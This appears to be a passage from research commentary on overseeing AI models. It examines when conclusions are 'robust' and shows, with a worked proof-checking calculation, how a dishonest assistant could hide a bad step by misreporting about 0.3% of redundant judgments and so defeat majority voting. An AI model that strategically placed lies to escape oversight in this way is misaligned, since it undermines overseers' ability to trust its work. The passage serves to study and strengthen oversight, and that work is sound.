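Chen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to find out which realistic tasks meet their condition, and the digit test involved only votes on selected images. Under the definition, a conclusion is robust if it rests on many judgments that each count for little and the margin is clear. A conclusion about whether most studies of a drug found a benefit could qualify, provided the result isn't close.

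Proofs in which every step must hold, programs that a single bug can break, and schedules that must have no conflicts aren't robust. Much of the work an overseer would want help with is of this kind.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of random human error but doesn't help much against an assistant that chooses where to lie. Suppose 11 people judge each of the proof's 200 steps, giving 2,200 answers. The assistant can hide one bad step by misreporting only six answers, or about 0.3%. The overseer would need about 1,100 random checks to bring the risk of missing all six below 5%, whereas putting each step to one person would take 200 checks.

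Coding can protect the parts of an argument that a program can evaluate, as in Guan and colleagues' method, but not the judgments that only a person can make. To test whether a real task is robust, a developer would have to look for the smallest set of wrong judgments that could reverse its conclusion. Testing with random errors would make the task look safer than it is, because a dishonest assistant would choose the most damaging errors.
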